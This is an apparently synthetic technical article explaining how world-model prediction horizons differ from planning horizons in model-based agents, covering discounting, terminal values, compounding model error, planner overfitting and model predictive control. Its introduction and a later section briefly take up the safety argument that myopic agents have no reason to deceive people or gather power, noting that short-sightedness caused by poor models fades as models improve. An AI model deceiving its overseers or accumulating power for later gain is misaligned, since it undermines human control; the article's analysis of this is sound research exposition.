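# World-model prediction horizon and planning horizon in model-based agents

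## What a world model's horizon and a planner's horizon are

A model-based agent is a program that chooses its actions by predicting their results. Its two main parts are a world model, which predicts what follows from taking an action in a given situation, and a planner, which uses those predictions to compare courses of action and choose one. Chess programs and many robot controllers work this way.

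The world model and the planner each cover a limited stretch of the future, and researchers tend to call any such limit "the horizon". The word covers at least four quantities, which can differ widely within a single agent. For example, an agent can pursue a reward hundreds of steps away using a model that learned to predict one step ahead. An agent can also plan only until tomorrow even if it has exact forecasts for the whole year.

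The difference matters for AI safety because some researchers argue that a myopic agent, one that ignores distant outcomes, has no reason to deceive people or gather power for later gain. Whether this argument applies to a given system depends on which of its horizons is short.

### States, actions, rewards and discounting

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how programs learn from reward. At each time step, the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A policy assigns each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. Designers usually want a policy that collects a large total reward over time, which is often not the one that takes the largest available reward at each step.

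To add up rewards that arrive at different times, an agent usually multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, once for every step the reward lies in the future. The total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the immediate reward. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, while at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight. The value of a state is the discounted total that the agent can expect from that state onwards.

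Suppose an agent must choose once between two options. Option A gives a reward of 1 now, and option B gives a reward of 10 after 20 steps. There are no other rewards. With γ = 0.95, B's discounted value is 10 × 0.95²⁰, or about 3.6, so B is the better choice. B would still be better if its reward came after 44 steps.

### How a one-step model can reach any distance

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of their surroundings, which they use to test actions before taking them. The paper reports that AI researchers have no agreed definition, and it broadly defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes from one state to the next, built with limited computing resources. Planning needs a narrower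 kind of model, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state and, where the task requires it, the reward.

A one-step model predicts only the next state and reward from the current state and an action. To look further ahead, the planner feeds each predicted state back into the model with the next candidate action. The resulting sequence is called a rollout. In the training rule given in Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the model is scored only on the next state and reward, although a rollout can run for any number of steps.

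If the agent observes the full state, a perfect one-step model is in principle enough to predict any number of steps ahead. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as an equation. If f is the true rule that turns a state and an action into the next state, then the state two steps ahead is f(f(s₀, a₀), a₁), and the state K steps ahead is the result of applying f K times. The long-range rule therefore contains no information that the one-step rule lacks. The same is true when each action has several possible results. The probability of reaching some state in two steps is then a sum over the possible states in between, where each term is the probability of reaching the in-between state times the probability of going from there to the final one.

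For example, suppose the state after choosing option B is a counter that starts at 20. The one-step rule is that the counter falls by 1 each step and the agent receives 10 when the counter reaches zero. Applying this rule 20 times predicts the payment exactly, even though the rule describes only one step.

Both conditions matter. Suppose the agent cannot read the counter and observes only a light that stays on while B is running. A model that predicts from the light alone cannot distinguish 15 remaining steps from 3, however well it learns. The usual remedy is a belief, which is a set of probabilities over the possible hidden states that the agent updates with each new observation. The Shanghai team include this in their account of the agent and its environment. In this example, the agent would only need to remember when B began. Learned models are also imperfect, and small errors can grow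 when a model takes its own predictions as input.

A model can make a long prediction in one pass instead of making many short ones one after another. Li and colleagues built one that takes the starting state and a whole sequence of actions and outputs the final state, without producing the states in between.

### Four quantities that share a name

Two of the quantities describe the world model, and two describe the planner.

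- The training horizon is the number of steps ahead over which training scores the model's predictions.
- The accuracy range is the number of steps ahead for which those predictions stay good enough for the task.
- The search depth is the number of steps the planner explicitly simulates before it scores a plan.
- The planning horizon is how far ahead an outcome can lie and still change the action the agent chooses.

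A model's training horizon sometimes indicates how far ahead its predictions stay accurate. Li and colleagues tested several models on simulated bodies, measuring the average squared gap between predicted and true positions and velocities. One model, ADM, was trained to predict at most 3 steps ahead. On a humanoid body making random movements, its error was 0.27 at one step and 10.8 at 16 steps. Li and colleagues' own model, trained on distances of up to 100 steps, started at nearly the same error (0.24) and reached only 3.3 at 200 steps, twice its training horizon.

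Other results from the same experiments do not fit this pattern. MoSim, a simulator with the physics of rigid bodies built in, predicts one time step at a time. On a simulated cheetah making random movements, its error at 200 steps was 0.32, lower than the 0.51 of the model with the 100-step training horizon. On movements that came mostly from an expert controller, MoSim's error had reached 11.0 by 100 steps, and by 200 the simulation had broken down numerically. A model's accuracy range therefore also depends on what the agent is doing and how much error the task can tolerate.

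Researchers can also vary the training horizon alone. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) compares versions of a model with training horizons of 1, 3, 5, 8 and 10 steps on navigation goals 25, 50 and 100 steps away, all well beyond the longest training horizon.

A planner's search depth is limited mostly by the computation it requires. With two possible actions per step, there are 32 sequences to compare over 5 steps and more than a million over 20. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) identifies this exponential growth as an important limitation of planning with a learned model. Practical planners examine only a sample of the sequences, but designers still tend to keep the search short, even when the model could predict further ahead.

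Short searches usually come with replanning. The agent simulates a fixed number of steps, carries out only the first action of the best plan, observes the real result, and plans again. Murphy's survey calls this receding horizon control. Replanning corrects for surprises, since each new plan starts from the true state, but it does not lengthen the planning horizon. An agent that searches 5 steps and replans at every step still has to choose between A and B at the start, when the reward from B is 20 steps away. It therefore takes A before any later plan could reach that reward.

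### Terminal value

Suppose a planner has a search depth of 5 and scores each plan by the discounted rewards within those five steps. A plan that begins with A scores 1. A plan that begins with B scores 0, because after five steps the counter is at 15 and B has produced no reward. The planner therefore picks A. Its world model is perfect and would have predicted B's reward if applied 20 times, but the planner stopped after 5.

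The standard repair is a terminal value: an estimate of everything that follows the last simulated step, which the planner adds to the plan's score. *HaM-World* (2026), which presents an agent for simulated control tasks, gives the formula for a search of any depth. At depth 5 it reads

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + γ⁴r₄ + γ⁵V(s₅)

where V(s₅) is the estimated value of the state in which the simulation stops. For option B that state is "15 steps to go", and its correct value is 10 × 0.95¹⁵, or about 4.63. Multiplying by 0.95⁵ for the five simulated steps gives 3.6, the same figure that a full 20-step search would have produced. Option A still scores 1, since nothing follows it. The planner now picks B. Its model and its search depth are what they were before, but its planning horizon has gone from 5 steps to at least 20.

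The estimate can be rough. The agent chooses B as long as V(s₅) is above about 1.3, so even an estimate more than two thirds too low could lead to the right choice. Designers can write such estimates by hand, as early chess programmers did when they counted pieces. More often, the agent learns them from experience. After enough runs in which B led to the reward, the state "15 steps to go" acquires a high value, and the agent then acts on a distant reward that it never simulates.

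Real controllers behave much like the one in the example. Model predictive control repeatedly uses a model to plan a short way ahead. Hatch and Boots (2021), in *The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control*, write that too short a prediction horizon makes its decisions myopic, and that adding an accurate value function as the terminal term effectively lets it reason over an infinite horizon. In *Reinforcement Learning of the Prediction Horizon in Model Predictive Control* (2021), a controller with a 5-step search had to steer around obstacles but stayed still in front of large ones. Adding a learned value function helped somewhat, and controllers with longer searches gained less. *Model-based Lookahead Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared searches of 2, 5 and 20 steps through a learned model, with and without a learned terminal value. At equal depth, the version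 with the terminal value did better.

Conversely, search can make up for a poor value estimate. *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025) found in experiments with a robot arm that a longer search improved performance when the learned value function was imperfect. With a perfect value function, a one-step search would be enough to act optimally.

An agent can sometimes act optimally using a very crude estimate of future reward. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) enumerated every state in 155 tasks from Atari games, other video games and grid mazes, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. They then examined an agent that rates each available action by the average total reward that follows when all later actions are random. In 104 of the tasks, always taking the top-rated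 action is optimal. The agent compares only its next actions, but the ratings include rewards up to the end of the episode. These tasks involve no chance once an episode has begun, so the proportion may not carry over to less predictable settings.

A distant outcome can also influence an agent's choice through the reward. Suppose a supervisor expects B to lead to a better outcome later and gives the agent 2 points immediately for choosing it. A planner that simulates a single step and has no terminal value will now pick B. Its choice reflects the supervisor's prediction, even though no part of the agent predicts beyond the next step.

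Discounting, by contrast, can make the planning horizon shorter than the search. With γ = 0.85, option B has a discounted value of only 0.39, so a planner that simulates all 20 steps still picks A. Many authors therefore use the discount factor to measure the horizon. *POMRL* (2022) defines an effective planning horizon as 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 steps at γ = 0.95. Laidlaw and colleagues use "effective horizon" differently, for a property of the task. It is roughly the number of steps an agent would need to search to find the best next action if it used random play to evaluate the positions at the end of the search.

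The figure 1/(1 − γ) is a rule of thumb rather than a cut-off. At γ = 0.9 it gives 10 steps, yet option B, 20 steps away, is still worth 1.2 and beats A. Even at γ = 0.85, the agent would choose B if its reward were more than about 26. A large enough reward can outweigh the discounting at any γ above zero. A search that stops after 5 steps, with no terminal value and no far-sighted supervisor, does impose a cut-off, so the planner would pick A whether the reward at step 20 was 10 or 10 million.

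### Short and long, in four combinations

The model and the planner have separate limits, so either horizon can be short or long. In the table below, a short model is one the agent relies on for only a few steps at a time, and a long model is one whose predictions stay accurate far ahead. A "long planner" has a long planning horizon, regardless of its search depth.

The simplest agent has a short model horizon and a short planning horizon. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* uses such an agent for comparison. It searches a fixed number of steps ahead through a learned one-step model, with no value estimate at the end. MBPO, introduced in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), combines a short model horizon with a long planning horizon. It runs its learned model for very few steps, sometimes just one, and uses the simulated steps as extra data to train a policy to maximize long-run reward.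 MBPO handled long tasks on which model-based methods often fail.

A battery scheduler can have a long model but a short planner. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) considers schedulers that have perfect information about the future but plan over a limited window, which it calls a "myopic horizon" when it is too short to include effects that matter. Such a scheduler could sell its charge at midday even though its exact forecast shows a higher price that evening. Both horizons are long in *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026), which trains models to predict states far in the future directly and plans by chaining together stretches of 50 to 100 steps each.

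| | Short planner | Long planner |
|---|---|---|
| Short model | Fixed-length search through a learned one-step model, with no terminal value | MBPO |
| Long model | Battery scheduler with exact forecasts and a short window | Planner built on jumpy world models |

Accuracy beyond what the planner uses may help little. An additional training objective made the jumpy models more accurate at long range, with the largest gains at 200 steps and more, but planning success rose by only about 5% relative to before. In the battery study, the value of a longer planning window was also limited. Past a certain length, further information adds no profit even when it is perfect, and extending the window only increases computing time.

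## How model error limits planning depth, and what long plans require of a model

A learned one-step model is never exactly right, and planning many steps ahead means repeatedly feeding the model its own predictions. The useful planning depth depends on how fast the errors grow and whether they change which plan ranks highest.

### How errors grow along a rollout

Suppose a model's prediction of the next state from a true state is off by at most e, whatever action the agent takes. In a rollout, only the first prediction starts from the true state. Each later one starts from the previous prediction, which is already slightly wrong, so its error combines a new error of at most e with the old error, which may have grown or shrunk during the step.

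The Lipschitz constant, L, limits how much the old error can grow. It is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states when the agent takes the same action in both. For a pole balanced on end, a small difference in tilt soon becomes a larger one, so L is above 1. A marble sinking through honey to the bottom of a bowl ends up in the same place wherever it started, so L can be below 1. Putting the two parts together gives

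error after H steps ≤ e + L × (error after H − 1 steps)

The error starts at 0, so its limit is e after one step, e + Le after two, and e + Le + L²e after three. This is a geometric series, and after H steps it adds up to

e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply eH when L = 1. The table works this out for a model with e = 0.01, and then shows how long a rollout can be before the limit passes 0.5.

| L | Limit on the error after 50 steps (e = 0.01) | Steps within 0.5 (e = 0.01) | Steps within 0.5 (e = 0.001) |
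|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11.6 | 18 | 41 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | no limit | no limit |

The same one-step accuracy can therefore be ample or useless over 50 steps, depending on the system. The benefit of improving that accuracy also depends on the system. At L = 1, cutting the one-step error to a tenth multiplies the model's range by ten. At L = 1.1, the same improvement adds only 23 steps, and each further tenfold improvement adds about 24. At L = 0.9, earlier errors shrink fast enough that the total error never exceeds 0.1, however long the rollout.

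Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this bound that also covers stochastic systems. They measure the gap between the predicted and true distributions by the average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. In their version, L can be the Lipschitz constant of either the real system or the model, whichever is smaller. The bound is exact for some deterministic linear systems, but elsewhere it is only an upper limit, and real errors can partly cancel. Asadi and colleagues also found that limiting the Lipschitz constant of a neural-network model during training was beneficial. Another remedy is to train the model on several steps at once, which removes part of the growth in the error bound that *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) derives.

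### From wrong predictions to lost value

An error in the predicted state matters to a planner only through the rewards it expects. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in work on exploration, connects the two. It compares the value of following one policy in the real environment with the value of following the same policy in the model. Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1, let e_R be the largest error in the predicted reward, and let e_T be the largest total difference between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state. A model that puts 1% of the probability on the wrong states has e_T = 0.02, because that 1% is missing in one place and extra in another. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the lemma as

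value error ≤ e_R/(1 − γ) + γe_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

The proof rests on the fact that a state's value is its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. Call the largest value error D. The model can go wrong in the immediate reward, by at most e_R. It can average over the wrong next states, which costs at most γ × (e_T/2) × 1/(1 − γ), since it misplaces at most e_T/2 of the probability and no two states differ in value by more than 1/(1 − γ). Finally, the next state's value may itself be wrong by up to D, which counts for γD after discounting. So

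D ≤ e_R + γe_T/(2(1 − γ)) + γD

and solving for D gives the lemma. The square comes from the transition errors doing damage twice over: one wrong transition can spoil all the reward that follows it, and there is an opportunity for a wrong transition at every step.

Suppose a model predicts rewards perfectly but misplaces 1% of the probability at each step. At γ = 0.9, the highest possible value is 10, and the lemma limits the value error to 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100 and the limit is 99, which is almost no guarantee.

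Lobel and Parr show that the lemma is too pessimistic here. Its proof counts another 1% of the probability as misplaced at every step, even after the total passes 100%. Their bound instead tracks how much of the probability is still in the right place, which is at least 0.99^t after t steps. At γ = 0.99 this halves the limit, to about 50. No bound that uses only these quantities can be tighter, because they construct a case that reaches this limit. In that case, the agent actually collects a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model gives it a 1% chance at each step of falling into a state with no reward. They point out that the model's error here acts exactly like extra discounting. The agent in effect plans with a discount factor of 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, so its effective planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ) falls from 100 steps to about 50.

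The return lost by planning in a model can be twice the model's largest error in estimating any single policy's return. This is because the model may underestimate the return of the best policy and also overestimate the return of the policy the planner chooses.

### How planners exploit a model's mistakes

The simulation lemma requires the model to be nearly right everywhere. Learned models are usually most accurate near their training data, but planners are not inherently restricted to that region. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second form of the lemma for this situation, which uses the model's average error on the collected data instead of its worst error but adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the policy that collected the data.

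Comparing many plans makes the problem worse. Suppose option A is worth 1, as before, and the agent also has 100 other plans, each really worth 0.5. The model scores A correctly, but its scores for the others contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest of those 100 scores will average about 1.25, so the planner will usually reject A for a plan worth half as much. With only five such plans, the highest score would average about 0.85, and the planner would usually choose A. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but searching more plans gives the planner more chances to find one whose score is far too high.

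*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) calls this planner overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits the noise in its data. The analogy suggests remedying it by making the planner choose from a smaller set of policies.

However, a planner only has to rank plans, and a model can rank them correctly even when its predictions are inaccurate. Suppose the model predicts that option B will yield its 10 points after 30 steps, when it actually takes 20. This large error lowers B's score from 3.6 to 2.1, but the planner still picks B over A. If no plan's score is off by more than x, the planner loses at most 2x by relying on the model, and it loses nothing if the best plan leads by more than 2x.

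Errors in parts of the state that don't affect reward are also harmless. This may partly explain why the jumpy world models described earlier improved more in long-range accuracy than in planning success.

### Better models justify longer planning horizons

If model errors compound and planners exploit them, an agent with a poor model might do better by planning less far ahead than its task calls for. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They evaluated policies with the task's discount factor but allowed the planner to use a lower one.

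One experiment used 1,000 random decision problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions, and built models of each problem from 5, 10, 20 or 50 random trajectories of 10 steps. It found the best policy in each model at various planning discount factors, then measured how well that policy did in the real problem at γ = 0.99. Planning with a discount factor below 0.99, which shortens the planning horizon, could give better results than planning with 0.99 itself, and the best planning discount factor tended to rise as the model got more data. When policies were evaluated in the learned model instead, a longer planning horizon always looked better, so an agent cannot use the model it plans with to detect that it is planning too far ahead.

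They explain this by the number of policies that could be optimal, which depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose the rewards are fixed but the transition probabilities can take any values. At γ = 0, only the policy that always takes the largest immediate reward can be optimal (assuming no ties), so errors in the transition probabilities cannot mislead the planner. As γ rises, more policies become optimal under some set of transition probabilities, and model error might lead the planner to overestimate any of them. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 1,024 policies that always take the same action in the same state, and at least 256 of them can be optimal when γ is close enough to 1.

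Jiang and colleagues turn this into a bound on the planner's loss, which is the sum of two costs. Writing γ' for the task's discount factor and R for the largest reward, the cost of being short-sighted is at most

R(γ' − γ)/((1 − γ')(1 − γ))

The loss from planning with a discount factor γ lower than the evaluation discount factor γ' falls to zero as γ approaches γ'. The loss from model error contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which also appears in the simulation lemma, and grows with the number of candidate policies. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has sampled each action in each state. The planning horizon that best balances the two losses therefore gets longer with more data.

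The bound correctly predicts the direction of the effect but is far too loose for choosing a discount factor. When Arumugam and colleagues computed it for the same kind of random problem, the best choice under the bound was γ = 0 until n reached about 50,000, and the full γ = 0.99 once n passed about 900,000. In their simulations, an intermediate value was already best with a few dozen trajectories, which replicates the original result. They also reduced overfitting by having the planner assume that some of its future actions would be random, which makes it harder to tailor a policy to the model's errors. The best amount of randomness fell as the data increased, nearly mirroring the rise in the best γ. A third method, limiting the complexity of the policy, also reduced overfitting.

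In *POMRL*, Khetarpal and colleagues later reproduced the effect on a 10-state problem. To separate the model's accuracy from the amount of data, they mixed varying amounts of correct prior knowledge into the model while keeping the number of samples fixed. Adding more prior knowledge raised the best planning discount and reduced the loss. They used this result to design agents that lengthen their planning horizon over a series of related tasks as they learn what the tasks have in common.

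The performance lost by planning over a short horizon also depends on the task. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) derive a bound on this loss that depends on how strongly actions influence the next state and how much states differ in value. If actions have no influence on the next state, planning with a discount factor of γ = 0 loses nothing. They also argue that short horizons become more attractive when the agent sees only part of the state, because averaging over states that look alike to the agent tends to reduce both quantities. Every finite problem has a discount factor above which the optimal policy stops changing, so planning further ahead than that has no benefit even with a perfect model.

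This is a reason to be careful with the experiments on random problems. In those problems, every action can send the agent to any of half the states, so an early choice soon stops mattering and ignoring the distant future loses little reward. But planning with γ = 0.85 instead of 0.95 makes the agent give up option B altogether, and no reduction in overfitting would make up for that if B is where the reward is.

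### Adjusting the depth to the state

A model's accuracy usually varies from state to state. A robot's model may predict the robot's own movements well but collisions poorly, so a single planning depth would be too short in open space and too long near a wall. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdaMVE, an algorithm that adjusts the depth for each state.

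AdaMVE uses short rollouts to learn a value estimate. It trains on the sum of the simulated rewards from each rollout and the current value estimate for the state where the rollout stops. Xiao and colleagues prove that the error in this total is at most a constant times the discounted sum of the model's one-step errors along the rollout. That discounted sum has the same form as a discounted sum of rewards, so the agent can learn to predict it for each state by the same methods, with the model's error at each step in place of reward. AdaMVE then averages over rollouts of different lengths, giving less weight to lengths with higher predicted error.

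In one experiment, an AdaMVE agent had to find a goal in a maze of four rooms, using rollouts of up to 5 steps. Its model was perfect in three rooms and predicted random positions in the fourth. The agent learned to use a depth of zero in the fourth room, relying entirely on real experience there, and longer rollouts elsewhere. It learned considerably faster than an agent with no model. The same method with a fixed depth of 5 did not settle on a policy.

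When the agent had to learn its model during the task, AdaMVE did no better than the methods it was compared with, because the model's errors kept changing while AdaMVE was forecasting them. It outperformed them only after Xiao and colleagues restricted the model's training to the half of the data with the smallest forecast errors. The best fixed depth in these tests was a single step.

AdaMVE varies only the length of its rollouts. Its planning horizon stays long even where it uses no rollout, because the value estimate serves as a terminal value. An agent can therefore stop relying on its model for the next few steps and still account for long-term rewards.

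### Limits from model error recede as models improve

Suppose that, in the earlier choice between A and B, B now requires the agent to carry out a fixed plan of 20 actions. The plan works only if the model predicted every step correctly. If each prediction is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the plan succeeds with probability p²⁰ and B is worth 3.6 × p²⁰. At p = 0.9, B is worth 0.44, so the agent should take A. B becomes the better choice once p passes about 0.938, and at p = 0.99 it is worth 2.9.

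The agent's goals and planner did not change between those figures. An agent that forgoes distant rewards only because its predictions are unreliable will start to pursue them when its model improves. In contrast, a search that stops after 5 steps with no terminal value misses B at both p = 0.9 and p = 1. Anyone who relies on an agent being short-sighted therefore needs to know what causes it. In this example, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of plan that has an even chance of success. For an unstable system, the gain can be much smaller, as the earlier table shows.

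Replanning weakens the limit even when the model is much less accurate than that. Suppose a wrong prediction adds only one step instead of ruining the plan, because the agent then observes the true state and tries again. At p = 0.9, B is then worth 3.2, compared with 0.44 for the fixed plan. B now beats A when p exceeds about 0.43, so the agent can take on a 20-step project even if its model is wrong slightly more than half the time.

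This depends on the mistakes being recoverable. If a wrong step sends a robot down a staircase, an accurate view of the new state does little to help. The agent must also choose B, so its planner has to count the benefit of the corrections the agent will make later. A planner that scored B as if the agent had to follow the original plan exactly would still choose A at p = 0.9. A terminal value learned from the agent's own experience can include this benefit, since the agent was replanning while it gathered that experience.

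### What pursuing long goals reveals about a model

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study what an agent must have learned about its environment if it succeeds at long goals. Their answer applies to any agent, including one that has no separate model or planner.

The analysis covers environments with a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach this state, then take that action there", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. An agent with failure rate d achieves every goal of depth up to n with at least 1 − d times the highest achievable probability.

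Theorem 1 of the paper shows that anyone who can observe which actions such an agent chooses for different goals can work out the environment's one-step transition probabilities. For a transition with true probability P, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − d)))

For P = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.105 at n = 51 and 0.033 at n = 501. Even for an agent with a failure rate of d = 0.9, the error is at most 0.1 at n = 501.

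The proof infers the agent's model from its choices between bets. Suppose an observer wants to know how often pressing a lever opens a door. The observer gives the agent a goal with two alternatives: press the lever 100 times and have the door open at most k times, or press it 100 times and have it open more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one alternative. If the door opens 30% of the time, a competent agent will bet on "more than k" when k is 10 and on "at most k" when k is 50. It will switch when k is near 30, which tells the observer that the probability is near 0.3. More presses make the estimate more precise, so deeper goals yield a more accurate model.

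The observer recovers a one-step model. Success at long goals thus requires accurate knowledge of single steps, but the theorem does not require the agent to have learned to predict distant states directly. Even a capable agent may also know very little about rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error at n = 501 and d = 0.1 can be 0.002, twice the probability itself.

Theorem 2 deals with myopic agents, whose goals all concern the state immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices need not narrow down any transition probability. If the agent prefers one lever to another, an observer may learn that the first is more likely to open the door, but the chances could be 90% and 20% or 6% and 5%. The theorem concerns what a myopic agent needs to know, so a particular myopic agent may still have an excellent model, as the battery scheduler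 does.

Richens and colleagues tested the recovery method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on varying amounts of random experience, and the agents with more experience could handle deeper goals. The average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate stayed within 0.04. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption that the failure rate is limited on every goal. This is some evidence that the result is robust, although the environment was very small.

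The proof assumes that the agent observes the full state and never chooses at random. It shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information. Richens and colleagues make no claim about whether the agent uses that information to simulate and compare plans.

A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), removes two of these restrictions. It extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. Without this condition, an agent could answer every bet by tossing a coin and succeed at least half as often as the best agent, even though its choices would reveal no world model.

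The extension to partly hidden environments holds even when every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states. The agent may never learn whether it won the bet, but it must know the odds to bet well. Cifuentes notes that the result fails for goals about what the agent observes, since an agent that can see nothing doesn't need to know the hidden states.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough. Suppose the agent can choose between the door opening on one press and staying shut on three presses in a row. If an optimal agent prefers the three failures, the probability of opening is at most 0.318. If it prefers the single success to four failures in a row, the probability is at least 0.276. Together, these two choices place the probability in a range about 0.04 wide. With such bets, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, which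 is faster than in the original theorem.

In all these results, depth is the number of subgoals, each of which may take any number of steps to reach. The goals have no deadline or discounting, so the agent loses nothing by being slow. Cifuentes warns that the result for partly hidden environments could fail if taking time were penalized. Most of the agents discussed so far do discount, and the theorems do not establish how much such an agent must know about its environment to plan a given number of steps ahead.

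## Model predictive control: short searches with a long-run objective

Long rollouts take a lot of computation, and they are often inaccurate when the model is learned. Model predictive control avoids them by searching a few steps ahead, acting once and then searching again. Engineers have used it for decades in chemical plants and power grids, and many robots now use it with learned models. Whether such a controller accounts for long-run consequences depends largely on how it scores the last state of each simulated plan.

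### The control loop

At every time step, the controller simulates candidate sequences of H actions, scores each by its predicted rewards (or costs) and any terminal value, and takes the first action of the best sequence. It then observes the real result and replans.

Suppose a car's controller acts ten times a second and searches 20 steps ahead. It plans two seconds of steering but executes only the first tenth of a second before planning again. The next plan also covers two seconds, so the end of the search keeps moving forward, which is why the method is called receding-horizon control. Many controllers start the next search from the 19 unused actions.

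### Prediction horizon and control horizon

Control engineers distinguish two horizons within a single search. The prediction horizon is the number of steps over which the controller simulates and scores a plan, so it is the same thing as the search depth. The control horizon is the number of steps during which the plan can still change the action. After that, the plan holds the last action constant. (Machine-learning papers often call the search depth the "planning horizon", even when a terminal value extends the agent's foresight well beyond it.)

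Generalized predictive control, which David Clarke and colleagues developed in the 1980s, sets the prediction horizon and the control horizon separately. Its objective sums the squared gaps between predicted output and target over the prediction horizon, plus a penalty for each change in the control signal. The signal can change only within the control horizon.

For example, suppose a room is at 0 degrees, the target is 20, and at each step the temperature moves a tenth of the way towards the heater's setting. Assume there is no penalty for changing the setting. If both horizons are 1, the controller sets the heater to 200, the only setting that reaches the target in one step. If the prediction horizon is 10 and the control horizon is still 1, the controller must pick one setting to hold for ten steps, and the best choice is about 41. It replans at each step and gradually lowers the setting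 towards 20.

A short control horizon also makes the search much smaller. With ten possible settings per step, there are ten billion possible sequences for ten steps but only 100 for two. In either case, outcomes after the tenth step don't affect the controller's choice.

### How a terminal cost makes a short search stable

A controller is stable if it brings the system back to its target after a disturbance. A short search can fail to do this even with a perfect model. Suppose the state is a single number x with a target of zero, and the controller chooses a push u. The next state is 1.2x + u, so x grows by 20% per step if the controller does nothing. Each step adds x² + u² to the total that the controller tries to minimize.

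The controller searches one step and puts a weight p on the square of the next state. It cannot change the current x, so it minimizes

u² + p(1.2x + u)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives u = −1.2px/(1 + p), which makes the next state 1.2x/(1 + p). The table shows three choices of p.

| Weight on next state | x is multiplied each step by | Total cost starting from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | no limit |
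| 1 | 0.6 | 2.125 |
| 1.952 | 0.406 | 1.952 |

With p = 0, the controller never pushes, because pushing adds to the cost now and reduces it only later. With p = 1, the controller also counts the cost of the next state, but nothing after that. This is enough to bring x to zero, at a total cost about 9% above the minimum.

The weight p = 1.952 makes px² equal to the entire future cost of starting at x under the best possible control. That cost is x² for the current state plus the minimum of the expression above, and that minimum is 1.44px²/(1 + p). The weight must therefore satisfy p = 1 + 1.44p/(1 + p), a simple case of the Riccati equation. With this weight, a one-step search picks the same action as a search over an infinite horizon.

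All three rows use the same model and search depth, and differ only in planning horizon. A deeper search could also have lengthened the planning horizon. With no terminal cost, a two-step search multiplies x by 0.6, the same as a one-step search with p = 1. Three steps reduce the factor to 0.441 and five reduce it to 0.407, which is almost optimal. The terminal cost achieves the same result without the extra simulation.

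The standard stability proof applies to searches of any depth with an exact model. It assumes that from any state, some action lowers the terminal cost by at least the cost of that step. At each time step, the controller can therefore reuse the rest of its previous plan and add such an action at the end. This plan's total cost is lower than the previous plan's by at least the cost of the step just taken, and the best new plan is at least as good. Since the total cannot go below zero, the cost per step must shrink to zero, and the system approaches its target.

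In the example, the condition holds for weights of 1.952 and above. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since any weight above 0.2 stabilizes this system.

### Searching by sampling: the cross-entropy method

Unlike the scalar example, a walking robot has no formula for the best action, so its controller has to try out sequences of actions in the model. The simplest approach, random shooting, draws many sequences at random and keeps the best, but good sequences become extremely rare as the number of actions grows.

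The cross-entropy method concentrates sampling near the action sequences that score well. It starts with a normal distribution for each action in the plan, draws several hundred sequences, and scores them using the model. It then keeps the best few, called the elites, and sets each distribution's mean and standard deviation to those of the elites. After several rounds, the samples cluster around a good plan.

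Suppose the plan is a single action and the best value is 0.8. The first distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best 10% of the samples lie within about 0.17 of the best value, so the second round samples around 0.79 with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Random shooting would need around 10²⁰ samples to find a sequence in which all 20 independent actions are this close to their best values. The cross-entropy method scores whole sequences, so it converges more slowly on 20 actions than on one, but each round still makes good values more likely for all of them.

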